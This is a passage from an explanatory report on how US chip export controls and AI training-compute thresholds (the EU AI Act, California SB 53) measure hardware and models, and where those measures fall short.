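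The rule also covers TPUs, neural processors and in-memory processors, so a shift from GPUs to TPUs would not weaken it. But it would be weakened by a shift to chips with less arithmetic and faster memory, because TPP leaves out memory bandwidth. This omission let the H20 stay under the limit while decoding about as fast as flagship chips. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. In January 2026, it allowed case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits.

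The second limit applies only to DRAM bandwidth. A Groq 3 chip reads its SRAM at 150 terabytes per second, 23 times the limit, but in normal use it has no DRAM bandwidth to count. At Nvidia's figure of roughly 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, it scores just under 10,000 on the first limit's measure, so it would appear to meet both limits too. A buyer would still need hundreds of the chips to run a large model.

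Some less conventional designs score lower still. Lightmatter's photonic processor scores about 1,050. Taalas's first chip does about 272 trillion operations per second when serving one user at 17,000 tokens per second, which gives a score of about 2,200 if officials count its numbers as 8-bit. Neither creates a serious gap today, because the photonic chip is slow and the Taalas chip can run only one small model. Larger versions would matter more. For analogue chips, even the bit length is unclear, since a current has no fixed number of digits.

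### How AI rules measure training

AI laws set thresholds based on the total operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models above 10^26. These totals depend on the algorithm, not the type of chip.

A dense model with 70 billion weights uses about 420 billion operations per training token, including the backward pass, so it crosses the EU threshold after about 24 trillion tokens. In the experiment described earlier, a mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute of a dense model and performed slightly better. If that saving held at this size, an equally capable model would need about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, which is well below the threshold. Training totals also exclude the extra computing a finished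 model does on hard problems, which faster decode chips would make cheaper. Thermodynamic chips would raise a more basic problem, because there is no agreed way to count a random sample from a noisy circuit as operations.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look. The EU law already lets the European Commission change its compute threshold and designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. She recommends thresholds that move over time and an index that combines several measures of risk.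 Those changes would make it harder for developers to know in advance which rules apply to a model they are about to train.

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, for example companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development. This would work the same way whatever chips or algorithms a company used. But it could miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as hardware and algorithms improve. California combines the two approaches and applies its strictest duties only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

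The obvious remedy for export controls is to count all memory bandwidth, including SRAM, and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia opposes tighter limits in general, and Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had encouraged Chinese competitors. Designers can also build chips that fall just below each new limit. Nvidia cut the speed of the A100's links to comply with the first rule in 2022, then cut arithmetic speed in the H20 to comply with the second. The H20 was on sale for about a year before the government restricted it. Officials could act faster if they restricted chips one by one, but a company that needs up to two years to design a chip would not know whether it could export the result.
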